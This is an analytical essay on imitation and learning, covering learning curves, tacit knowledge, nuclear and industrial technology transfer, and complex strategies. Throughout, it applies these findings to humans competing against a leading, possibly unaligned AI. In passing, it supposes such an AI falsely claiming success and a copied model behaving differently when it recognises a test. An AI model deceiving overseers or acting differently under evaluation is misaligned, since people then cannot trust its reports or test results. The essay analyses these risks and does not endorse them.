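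Suppose a leader and a follower make identical products with a 20% learning rate, so each firm's cost per unit falls by 20% every time its cumulative output doubles. If the cost is $100 after 1,000 units, it falls to about $51 after 8,000. A leader that has made 8,000 units can charge $60 and earn about $9 on each unit, while a follower that has made only 1,000 would lose $40 on each at that price, even with a perfect copy of the product.

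A follower that can afford these losses will narrow the gap. Once each firm has made another 8,000 units, the leader's cost is about $41 per unit and the follower's is about $49. But the leader's lower costs let it charge less and win more of the sales. If it keeps making eight units for every one the follower makes, the follower's costs will stay almost twice as high indefinitely.

This calculation assumes that a follower learns only from its own production. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested that assumption on computer memory chips. Experience matters a great deal in this industry because it reduces the share of chips that are faulty and have to be thrown away. That share can be as much as 90% early in a product's life and can fall below 10% as the chipmaker gains experience.

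Irwin and Klenow had quarterly sales data for 32 firms and seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and its market share, using a standard model in which firms with lower costs sell more. They then measured a firm's experience as

*E* = *Q*(firm) + *α*[*Q*(country) − *Q*(firm)] + *γ*[*Q*(world) − *Q*(country)],

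where each *Q* is the total number of chips produced so far. If *α* and *γ* were 0, firms would learn nothing from their rivals. If both were 1, a rival's chip would teach a firm as much as one of its own.

The learning rate averaged 20%, and *α* averaged 0.28 in the main estimates. The spillover, *γ*, averaged 0.32 in those estimates, so a firm learned over three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. It learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. But rivals' combined output was usually more than three times a firm's own, so most firms gained more experience in total from their rivals than from their own production. At a spillover of 0.3, this is true of any firm with less than about 23% of the world's output to date.

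Spillovers of this size greatly reduce the follower's losses in the example. With a spillover value of 0.3, the leader has the equivalent of 8,300 units of experience and the follower has 3,400, so their costs are about $51 and $67 per unit. At a price of $60, the follower loses about $7 on each unit instead of $40.

The estimates depend on how strongly buyers respond to price, which Irwin and Klenow had to assume. Under other plausible assumptions, the average spillovers range from about 0.2 to 0.4. The data also do not show how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs, talked to one another or worked on joint ventures. If the knowledge spread mainly through people, followers would probably learn less from an AI that employed nobody.

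Experience with one generation of chips rarely gave chipmakers much of an advantage in the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial effect in only two of the seven cases they tested. Seven inexperienced firms entered the market with the 64K generation, and five existing firms left. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so a follower that fell behind soon had another chance.

A leader that is first to sell each generation of a product can stay ahead of a follower that copies every one. Suppose each generation sells for four years and earns a total profit of $100 million a year. If the follower's copy arrives after two years and the firms then share the profit equally, the leader earns $300 million from each generation and the follower earns $100 million. The leader can spend the extra $200 million on research and factories for the next generation.

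Greater resources can overcome this kind of lead. Suppose the leader has made 8,000 units and makes 4,000 more a year, while the follower has made 1,000 and has enough factories to make 40,000 a year. The follower will pass the leader's total output in about ten weeks. Humans who held most of the world's factories could overtake an AI in a similar way once they had a working copy of its product, provided they could sell that many units.

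Matching the AI would be much harder if it also learned more from each unit it produced. Irwin and Klenow found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster than others, but the firms were all of broadly similar ability. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate efforts to improve production, not to volume alone, which suggests that a producer that is better at making improvements would have a steeper curve.

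Suppose an AI and humans started with the same costs and there were no spillovers between them. Each time their total output doubled, the AI cut its costs by 30% and humans cut theirs by 20%. After the AI's output had doubled six times, humans would need to have made about 12 times as many units as the AI to match its costs. After 12 doublings, they would need to have made about 145 times as many, which is more than their 99-to-1 advantage in resources could be expected to provide.

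## Tacit knowledge that documents and products do not carry

Engineers who have made thousands of units of a product usually know more about making it than they could put in a manual. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". If a leader depends on such knowledge, a follower with the product, the drawings and even the leader's help may still not get the same results.

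People often use "tacit knowledge" to mean four different things. A firm may keep a recipe secret although it could easily write it down. Staff may leave out a detail because nobody realised that it mattered, or because a journal had no room for it. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how a metal surface looks when it is clean enough to bond. Other knowledge is bodily skill. An engineer can write down the physics of balancing a bicycle, and perhaps build a machine that uses it, but reading the equations does not teach a person to ride.

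A follower can learn a secret by spying or buying a licence, and can learn an unwritten detail by asking the right question. The follower needs a demonstration to learn what words can't convey, and practice to learn a bodily skill. The copying argument assumes that the follower sees what the leader does. Secrecy undermines that assumption, but the other three obstacles can defeat even a follower who sees everything.

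According to Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied tacit knowledge since the 1970s, argues that even cycling takes more than a trained body, because riding in traffic also requires understanding unspoken conventions. These conventions belong to a community, as a language does, and no individual rider decides what they are.

### Copying a laser and a measurement

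Collins's first case was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had developed it, and several British laboratories were trying to build their own. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that nobody succeeded from written sources alone, or by learning from a go-between who had not built a working laser. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had built one, and even that was sometimes not enough. A go-between could repeat anything he had been told, so the builders probably knew things they did not or could not tell him.

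Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a later case in more detail. Physicists wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors because sapphire seemed to have a very high quality factor, or *Q*, which measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the size of its vibrations after *t* seconds is proportional to e^(−π*ft*/*Q*). A team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for about 20 years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. In a crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, vibrations would take about 53 minutes to shrink to 37% of their original size at the Moscow value, and less than seven minutes at the lower one.

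The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, and uses a laser to measure how long the vibration takes to die away. Energy escapes through the thread, its clamp and any remaining air, so most mistakes make the measured time too short.

In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. Chekhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week of work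 the group measured a *Q* above 10⁸. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the Russians' success did not depend on having special crystals. By September, a member of the group had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Moscow team had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but not how much to use. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the amount by eye. Chekhov sometimes greased a thread by running it behind his ear, and the group found that this worked with only some people's skin. He also used very short threads, because they were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The book had a diagram of a crystal on a thread that short, but a reader could easily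 have taken it for a simplified drawing. Chekhov also halved the time spent pumping out air before each trial run, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement.

Much of this could have been explained in a letter. Chekhov could have told the Glasgow group to shorten the thread if he had known that theirs was long. Collins calls this mismatched salience, where the two sides attend to different details, so one doesn't think to mention something and the other doesn't think to ask about it. The right amount of grease and the care needed in clamping the thread were harder to express, and the group learned them by watching. Collins found no sign that the visitors had passed on anything that people can never put into words, because both groups already shared the language and habits of physics, whereas people and an AI might have much less in common.

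The visits also taught the Glasgow group how hard the measurement was. They were tempted to accept a value after a morning of consistent readings, whereas Chekhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. A few days in Moscow convinced them that the Russian results were genuine, which kept them going through months of failure. A physicist who had struggled with another kind of laser told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it." People trying to copy an AI would get the same encouragement from successes they could verify. But an AI could also falsely claim success, and people whose copies kept failing would find it hard to tell whether the claim was false or the task was just difficult.

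Personal contact was not essential in the sapphire case, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. His cases therefore show that written accounts can be inadequate even among experts in the same field, but they don't show how much longer copying takes without a visit.

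### Building from somebody else's design

Governments trying to copy nuclear weapons have had far more money and urgency than any physics department. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge was crucial there too. Their evidence comes from the history of several national programmes and interviews with nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories.

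The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much practical skill it would take. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems.

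The dates below come from the version of the study that MacKenzie included in *Knowing Machines*.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A diagram and detailed description from a spy at Los Alamos |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
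| France | 1955 | 1960 | Scientists who had worked on producing nuclear material, but not on designing bombs |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and some design data |

The Soviet Union and Britain each set out to copy an American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet project, said that information from a spy did little to reduce the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that many. The British veterans of Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. The British plans from 1944 were for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

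These dates make copying a design look harder than it was, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material. The countries also differed in resources and urgency, and MacKenzie accepts that nobody can calculate from this record how long the design work alone would take. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, but colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that this judgement was important. The first test in each of the later programmes seems to have worked. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter most when a follower is starting out.

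Public information can be enough for a follower to produce a design. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who did not know how nuclear weapons worked to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they did not have to build the weapon, and building was where Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble.

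Few followers have had such free access to a leader's technology as the Allies had to Germany's after the Second World War. American and British investigators went through German factories and laboratories looking for technology to exploit, and an agency called FIAT gathered much of what they found. By the end of the first year of occupation, it had processed more than 23,000 reports, collected 53 tons of documents and shipped 108 items of equipment, some of them entire plants, according to the military history site EUCMH (2022).

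The historian Douglas O'Reagan found that even this access was often insufficient. According to a summary of his research by CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, the Americans and British came to realise that they had detailed notes but frequently lacked the know-how that comes from training on the job. *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of O'Reagan's book in Physics Today, emphasises his conclusion that the transfer could not succeed without people. O'Reagan (2014) points out that the earliest British patents were already meant to attract foreign technicians who would teach their crafts to local apprentices. His evidence comes from archives and does not put a value on the documents, so they may still have been very useful to firms that already had the relevant skills.

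Transferring know-how is expensive even when both sides want it to happen. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of all the resources needed to successfully move a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country to a plant in another. Across 26 projects, this averaged about 19% of total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. The leader in such a project hides nothing and sends its own engineers to help. People copying a hostile AI would need the same training and troubleshooting but wouldn't have that help.

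### Translated manuals in Japan

Japan could hardly have industrialised as fast as it did if know-how could pass only from person to person. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that a country needed technical books in its own language before it could adopt the technologies of the British Industrial Revolution. Codification means putting know-how into a form others can learn from, such as a manual or a drawing. The three economists searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

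Japan had very few technical books either, and Japanese had no words for many of the machines, so translators had to coin new words and agree on them. The government solved this problem by producing dictionaries. One translator named the telegraph *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message", which readers could easily remember. At least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. Japan's national library held 706 technical books published by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890.

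Many large cotton mills in Japan set up schools for their workers, with textbooks that were mainly translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British machine maker. Before there were good dictionaries, the founder of the country's first cotton mill had to have an English book on spinning translated into Dutch, which he could read. The translation alone took a year.

To test whether codification caused growth, Juhász and her co-authors worked out which industries had the most to learn. They compared the words in English manuals for each industry with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852. Each set of texts becomes a list of word frequencies, with less weight on words that are common everywhere. If *b* is the list for the patents and *m* is the list for an industry's manuals, the industry's score is

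(*b* · *m*) / (|*b*| × |*m*|).

The score is 0 if the two sets of texts share no words, and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, while lead scored 0.007. The scores do not depend on which books Japan translated, so officials could not have biased them by choosing books for industries that were already promising.

Japanese industries with higher scores grew faster. In industries that scored one standard deviation higher, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 19 points). Productivity in those industries grew 1.2 points a year faster, which adds up to about 35% over 25 years. In most countries without many technical books, high-scoring industries tended to do worse than others.

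The timing also fits. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in Japan's high-scoring industries than in the rest. This reversed around 1890, soon after the surge in technical books, and the advantage of high-scoring industries was statistically clear by 1895. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and changed its government in 1868, too early for either event to explain the timing well.

The comparison with Europe provides weaker support. In regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, high-scoring industries grew less than one point a year faster than average-scoring ones for each standard deviation in score. That advantage was 7.8 points larger than in other regions outside Japan, but mostly because high-scoring industries in those other regions grew 7 points more slowly than average-scoring ones. Juhász and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in Japan because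 a late starter had more to learn.

Japan's government also hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, who provided more than 9,500 person-years of work, and it paid for Japanese students to go abroad. One official had urged the country to buy "a live machine", meaning an instructor, with each dead one. Industries that could learn a lot from British patents could probably also learn a lot from British engineers, and engineers who trained in the 1870s would have reached senior positions at about the time the books became plentiful. The study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of reading from that of teaching.

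In their conclusion, Juhász and her co-authors describe codified knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for industrial growth at the time, and note that using it also takes education and investment in tacit knowledge. China had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet its growth did not pick up until after 1976, a delay they attribute mainly to Mao's policies. Even so, 2,400 foreigners could not have taught every mill worker in Japan in person, and books enabled the people they did teach to teach many others.

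### Tacit knowledge as a cost

This makes it more useful to think of most tacit knowledge as expensive to write down than as impossible to write down. Suppose it costs *t* to train each newcomer in person, and *m* to train one who has a manual. If the manual costs *W* to write, it is worth writing for *n* newcomers when

*n* > *W* / (*t* − *m*).

If writing the manual takes 1,000 days and reduces training from 50 days per person to 10, it saves time overall once more than 25 newcomers use it. This helps explain why the Japanese government had to pay for translations. Many firms benefited from each translation, but a private translator could not stop others from paraphrasing it and selling their own version.

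The newest know-how is usually tacit, partly because few people need it yet and it may be out of date by the time a manual is written. Collins describes how this changes as a field matures. Scientists learn which details matter and can then explain them, and manufacturers build the difficult steps into equipment that anyone can operate. He also suggests a simple improvement to scientific papers: experimenters could report how many attempts a result took, so that others would know how long to keep trying.

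Buying equipment to replace skill does not always work. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought computer programs and specialised machinery from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid disabled its reactor in 1981, which explains some of the delay, but MacKenzie also points to a shortage of skilled people. Even in the American programme, written specifications never covered everything, and production workers learned to fill the gaps.

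How much codification helps a follower depends on who has a reason to do it. The Japanese government could translate British manuals because British authors had already written them for British readers. An unaligned AI would have no reason to write manuals for its rivals. People could try to work out its methods and write the manuals themselves, but they would have to revise them whenever the AI improved.

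Tacit knowledge can also disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if a generation of nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if they had the old drawings. People who handed most of their work to AI could lose skills in the same way, including some needed to copy a rival AI.

### Know-how in a file

An AI model's know-how is largely in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file that stores them can copy it exactly, and with the right software and computers the copy will have the same skills as the original, including ones that nobody can describe. The Glasgow group could not copy Chekhov's skills this way and invited him to visit instead.

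But people cannot read the parameters as instructions. Although researchers have extracted some concepts from a chess program, an engineer cannot learn how a model designs a drug or wins a negotiation by reading billions of numbers. Someone with the file can therefore use the skill without learning it. People with tacit knowledge can usually judge when to apply it, but having the file does not give someone that judgment.

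Unaided people would gain least from obtaining the leading AI's file. If the AI is unaligned, an exact copy has the same unwanted goals, so running it would give them a second unaligned AI to control. They could still benefit from work they could check, such as a drug design, but using anything else would mean trusting a copy of the AI they were trying to compete with.

People with a weaker aligned AI would gain more. Their AI could run the copy in isolation, give it thousands of problems, and change one detail at a time to see what affected its answers. The Glasgow physicists, by contrast, could only watch Chekhov for a week at a time. The weaker AI could use its test results to write out some of the copy's methods in a form that it or its users could apply. It might fail if a method required more ability than it had, and the copy might behave differently when it recognized a test.

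Exact copying helps people most when they have an aligned AI as capable as the leader, because they can then copy their own file. In Christiano's example, only one human group would need to build such an AI. If that group was willing to share it, each of the other 98 would have the same skills as soon as it had computers to run the AI on, without an apprenticeship.

A leading AI that had learned something useful could add it to the parameters of all its copies, while human organisations would still have to train people one at a time. People who relied on their own skills would therefore fall behind in spreading know-how as well as in acquiring it.

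The file also leaves out some of the knowledge that made the leader successful. The people or AI systems that trained the model know which methods they tried, which ones failed and how they fixed problems, and a follower could recover little of this from the parameters. A follower that obtained the file would match the model's current abilities but might not be able to train the next model.

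## Complex strategies and why nearly exact copies fail

A leader with tacit knowledge knows how to do something but cannot put all of that knowledge into words. Sometimes a leader does not even know why it succeeds. An airline may be profitable because of its aircraft, its routes, its staff contracts or some combination of these, and its managers may disagree about which. A follower could interview all of them and watch them work for a year, and still copy the wrong things.

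Economists call this problem causal ambiguity. Lippman and Rumelt (1982), in *Uncertain Imitability*, described it as ambiguity about "the nature of the causal connections between actions and results", and used it to explain why some firms stay more profitable than others even when none has any market power. Klein (2012), in *Why Do Firms Differ?*, reprints a summary of their model. Each firm pays a fixed cost to enter an industry, chance determines how efficient it will be, and inefficient firms leave. Suppose entry costs $10 million, and one entrant in five ends up with a process worth $50 million while the others get nothing. Each survivor makes a profit of $40 million, but the average entrant only breaks even. A newcomer can see that the survivors are profitable, but it can only pay $10 million and take the same gamble.

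Lippman and Rumelt allowed that the leading firm, as well as its rivals, might not know what causes its success. Later work often assumed that the leader does know. In *Causal ambiguity*, Reed and DeFillippi (2014) trace the rivals' confusion to tacit knowledge, complicated combinations of skills, and assets that suit only one firm's way of working. A strategy can therefore be ambiguous even if every part of it is written down.

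Like the airline's managers, an AI might be unable to explain why its strategy worked, for example if it had found the strategy through millions of simulated attempts. Even an honest AI could not then tell people which parts to copy.

### Choices that depend on one another

Followers can also fail when nothing is hidden from them. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) demonstrated this with a model in which the strategy's complexity is the only obstacle to copying it. The model leaves out the usual barriers to imitation, such as scarce resources and threats from the leader.

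Rivkin uses an NK model, a type of model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. A strategy is a list of *N* yes-or-no choices, such as whether to raise a price or open a shop. How much each choice contributes to the firm's performance depends on that choice and *K* others. The computer draws this contribution at random, between 0 and 1, for every combination of those *K* + 1 choices. The firm's performance is the average of its *N* contributions.

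Researchers picture the result as a landscape. Each possible strategy is a place, its height is its performance, and neighbouring places differ in a single choice. If *K* is 0, the choices are independent and the landscape has one peak, which a firm can reach by improving one choice at a time. As *K* rises, the landscape becomes rugged, with many local peaks, which are strategies that no single change can improve, although much better ones may exist elsewhere. When every choice affects every other, a strategy has a one in *N* + 1 chance of outperforming all its neighbours, so there are about 2^*N*/(*N* + 1) local peaks. With 20 choices, that is nearly 50,000.

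Three choices are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose an established airline is considering copying three practices of a more profitable low-cost rival: flying one type of aircraft, flying directly between cities instead of through a hub, and keeping stops between flights short.

| Practices the airline copies | Its performance, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One aircraft type | 40 |
| Direct flights | 50 |
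| Short stops | 45 |
| One aircraft type and direct flights | 35 |
| One aircraft type and short stops | 55 |
| Direct flights and short stops | 48 |
| All three | 80 |

A cautious airline tries one practice at a time, finds that each makes things worse, and gives up. An airline that copies two of the three practices also ends up below 60, even though adding the third would bring it to 80.

Rivkin found that followers who relied on small improvements soon got stuck on low local peaks, while small errors badly hurt those who tried to copy a successful strategy whole. According to *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, an organisation's original form also has a lasting effect on what it becomes, because it influences which peak the organisation finds.

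A follower can't calculate the best strategy either. Rivkin showed that the problem is computationally intractable, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Just 100 yes-or-no choices have about 10³⁰ combinations. The leader faces the same difficulty and has probably not found the best strategy, but it only needs to have found a better one than its rivals, through skill or luck.

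### What a small error costs

Suppose a follower has a 95% chance of copying each choice correctly, and its errors are independent. The chance of perfectly copying a strategy with *N* choices is then 0.95^*N*. That is 36% for 20 choices, but only 0.6% for 100, where the follower will make five errors on average.

How much those errors matter depends on how the choices interact. This is simplest to calculate with a scoring rule from *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen, Yi and Lee, 2019). Choices come in groups of *k*, and a group earns its points only if the firm gets every choice in it right. If the leader has every choice right and the follower copies each one with accuracy *a*, the follower can expect to earn a fraction *a*^*k* of the leader's score.

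| Choices in each group | Share of the leader's score at 80% accuracy | At 95% accuracy | At 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |

Five errors in 100 independent choices lower the follower's score by 5%, but if the choices come in groups of 20, the same five errors can reduce the score to zero if one falls in each group. The loss is less severe in the NK model, because a disrupted choice gets a new random contribution instead of nothing, but errors spread in the same way.

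A long strategy is easy to copy well if its parts work separately, because the total number of choices does not affect the expected score. A follower copying 100 choices in groups of five can expect 77% of the leader's score, even though it will almost never produce a perfect copy.

Accuracy matters much more when the groups are large. With groups of ten, increasing accuracy from 95% to 99% raises the follower's score from 60% to 90% of the leader's. People might get that improvement from an aligned AI that was weaker than the leader but good at noticing and checking details. The aligned AI would not need to understand why the strategy worked.

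A score of 60% might also be enough for humans who started with most of the resources, unless the strategy was for growth and the shortfall compounded.

### Why a leader can copy itself

A successful company usually wants to repeat its strategy in new places, so complexity is a problem for the leader too. In *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), Rivkin found that both the leader and its rivals can easily reproduce simple strategies, while neither can reproduce very intricate ones. The leader can reproduce a moderately complex strategy where its rivals fail, as long as it has better information about the original.

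The scoring rule gives a similar pattern. Suppose the leader reproduces each of its own choices with 99% accuracy and a rival manages 90%. If the choices are independent, the leader's new branch gets 99% of the original score and the rival gets 90%. With groups of 25 choices, the leader's branch gets 78% and the rival 7%. With groups of 300, the leader's branch gets 5% and the rival almost nothing. The gap is widest with groups of about 25.

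When the chipmaker Intel moves a manufacturing process to a new plant, its engineers follow a policy called Copy Exactly. They reproduce everything that might affect the result, including equipment, settings and materials, even if they think they could improve on it, because nobody can be sure which details matter. They then compare measurements from the two plants to check that they match. The policy is good evidence that people can copy a very complex process without fully understanding it. But Intel owns both plants and can inspect every machine in the original, while a rival would have much less information to work from.

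An AI would have an even greater advantage, because exact copies of its parameters would lose nothing, no matter how many choices interacted. The gap between the AI and its human rivals would then keep widening as its strategies became more complex, instead of closing again as it does in Rivkin's model. The AI's copies might still make mistakes when adapting to new circumstances.

A leader could try to deter imitation by making the parts of its strategy more interdependent, but this would also make better strategies harder to find. *The Dual Role of Modularity* (2008) describes this trade-off. If a strategy consists of separate modules, the leader can improve each one without disrupting the rest, but rivals can also copy them one at a time. An AI trying to improve quickly might therefore choose a modular design, even though people could copy it in pieces.

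### How much to copy, and from whom

A follower that can't copy the leader exactly has to decide how much to copy. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) simulates five firms with 12 choices each. A firm improves one choice at a time until no single change helps. It then copies a fixed number of randomly picked choices from the best performer and starts improving again. The results below are averages over 1,000 runs. "Similar" firms get the same performance from the same choices, while "different" firms share only four of the 12 rules that determine what a choice contributes.

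| Follower and leader | Other choices each one depends on | Best number to copy, judged after 10 periods | Best number to copy, judged after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2 | As many as possible, though the gain is slight beyond 8 | About 5, with little loss from copying more |
| Similar | 10 | 10 | An intermediate number |
| Different, and the follower knows which rules they share | 2 or 10 | None | None |
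| Different, and the follower does not know | 2 or 10 | None | 1 to 3 |

Between similar firms with highly interdependent choices, copying about three of twelve choices was worse in the short run than copying none. The new practices clashed with the old ones, and the firm was unlikely to recover. Copying ten worked well because it preserved most of the interactions, and the firm could often work out the last two through small improvements. The bolder airline in the earlier example could do the same if it kept going after its first bad results.

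In the long run, these firms did best by copying an intermediate number of practices, because the disruption pushed them off a local peak and made them search again. That search sometimes led to a better strategy than the leader's. Csaszar and Siggelkow conclude that copying has two separate uses, mimicking a high performer and dislodging a firm from its habits, and that only the first requires accuracy.

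The second use would probably help people less against a more capable AI. The leader in the simulation is only the best of five firms that search in the same limited way, so it has usually missed something better. Csaszar and Siggelkow note that if the leader has already found the highest peak, followers should copy as much as they can. A very capable AI would presumably be closer to that peak than an ordinary firm, so people would be less likely to stumble on something better.

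People's circumstances may also differ from those of the AI they copy. An AI's way of running a business might depend on thousands of identical workers who never sleep, and a human company that adopted parts of it could do worse than before. The main exception is a self-contained module. Csaszar and Siggelkow suggest that the US government's prisoner air service could probably copy American Airlines' engine maintenance, although the two organisations have little else in common. Similarly, people could use an AI's drug or battery design without running their companies the way the AI runs its own.

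Posen and colleagues compared copying practices from the single best performer with benchmarking, in which a follower looks for practices that several leading firms share. Xerox may have been the first to make benchmarking a formal strategy, when cheaper copiers from Canon and other Japanese rivals threatened its business in the late 1970s.

In the simulations, copying the best performer worked better than benchmarking, which copies practices common among successful firms, when the same practices suited every firm. Benchmarking suffered from bandwagons, because a bad practice that happened to be common among successful firms spread further each time another firm copied it. Benchmarking did better when groups of firms faced different conditions, because it tended to keep firms within their own group's practices, while firms that copied the best performer imported practices that did not suit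 them.

If people and AI face very different conditions, this result favours learning from the most successful human groups. That would be safer than copying the AI, but would not by itself close the gap. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, argue that competition helps imitators by producing a varied succession of leaders to learn from. People trying to match one AI that always stayed ahead would not have that variety.

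### What professional gamers copy

*Partial Imitation of Competitors due to Asymmetries in Internal Interdependencies* (Balachandran and Clement, 2024) studies what real teams choose to copy, whereas simulated firms copy what the programmer specifies. It uses records of professional matches in the video game DOTA 2, where prizes often exceed $1 million. In each match, two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building. Each player has one of five standard roles and picks one of more than 100 characters, called heroes, with different abilities.

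The data cover 13,874 matches between 2014 and 2017 and include every keystroke and mouse click of 10,266 players. Teams learn most about the opponents they face directly, and the tournaments assign those opponents more or less at random. Companies, by contrast, usually choose which rivals to watch, which makes it hard to tell what causes them to copy.

Balachandran and Clement measured how closely each player worked with each teammate. They identified sequences in which players acted near one another and within three seconds of the previous action, then calculated the share of a player's sequences that involved each of the other four. A player might share 50% of them with one teammate and 80% with another. The distance between these percentages for two players in the same role shows how differently their teams organise that role.

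Teams did copy their opponents. When two more of a team's last 20 opponents had used a hero in a given role, the team's chance of doing the same rose by about 1.8 percentage points, a large increase given that the average chance was just under 1%. This effect was about 27% weaker when the teams differed by one standard deviation more in how they organised the role. Communication and experience of playing together increased copying more when that difference was large, perhaps because they made players more confident that they could adjust.

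This evidence is useful because teams copied selectively even though they could see their opponents' heroes and how they used them. They behaved as if they expected that a hero suited to one team's way of playing would fit badly into another's. The study does not measure whether copying helped teams win, so it supports the idea behind the simulations without testing their main prediction. The teams' internal organisation was also not randomly assigned, so something else about a role could explain part of the result.

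### Copying without understanding

Poor copies sometimes turn out well. *When mimicry leads to divergence* (Balachandran and Clement, 2025) cites the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 observation that firms may "unconsciously innovate" by imitating badly. It also gives the example of the Boston Manufacturing Company, which helped establish the American textile industry with power looms partly copied from English ones. Because of export restrictions, the company could observe only some of the parts and had to improvise the rest.

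Experiments suggest that people can improve a technology without understanding it. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The volunteers worked in chains of five. Each person saw the previous person's last two wheels and how fast they went, then had five attempts.

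The wheels got faster along the chain, but the volunteers' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. In another version, they could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Most theories covered only one of the two physical factors that mattered, and people who received a theory tended to explore less.

These results weaken the premise that a follower must understand what it copies. People could take an AI's design for a battery, try small changes and keep the ones that worked, without knowing why they worked. But the wheel experiment had only four adjustable parts and gave an exact speed within seconds. A plan to win an election or take over an industry has many more parts, may take years to show results, and can't be rerun with one detail changed.

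Experimenting and observing also solve different problems. *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* distinguishes complexity, which makes it hard to learn by doing, from causal ambiguity, which makes it hard to learn by watching. It concludes that most firms should do both. A follower can watch the leader to find a promising place to start, then experiment to fix the errors in its copy.

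### Learning only from the winners

Copying also goes wrong when followers look only at successes. Denrell (2003) argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that managers misjudge risky practices because the firms those practices ruined are no longer there to study.

Suppose 500 firms follow a safe strategy and earn $10 million each. Another 500 bet everything on one product. One in ten of these earns $50 million, and the rest go bankrupt and earn nothing. Somebody who later studies the surviving firms will find that the top 50 all gambled and earn five times as much as the others. But counting the bankrupt firms, the gamblers earn an average of $5 million, half as much as the safe firms, and a follower that copied the top firms would probably go bankrupt.

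Benchmarking does not solve this problem, because the successful gamblers all used the same practice that ruined the others. The follower also needs to know what the unsuccessful ones did, which is often hard to find out.

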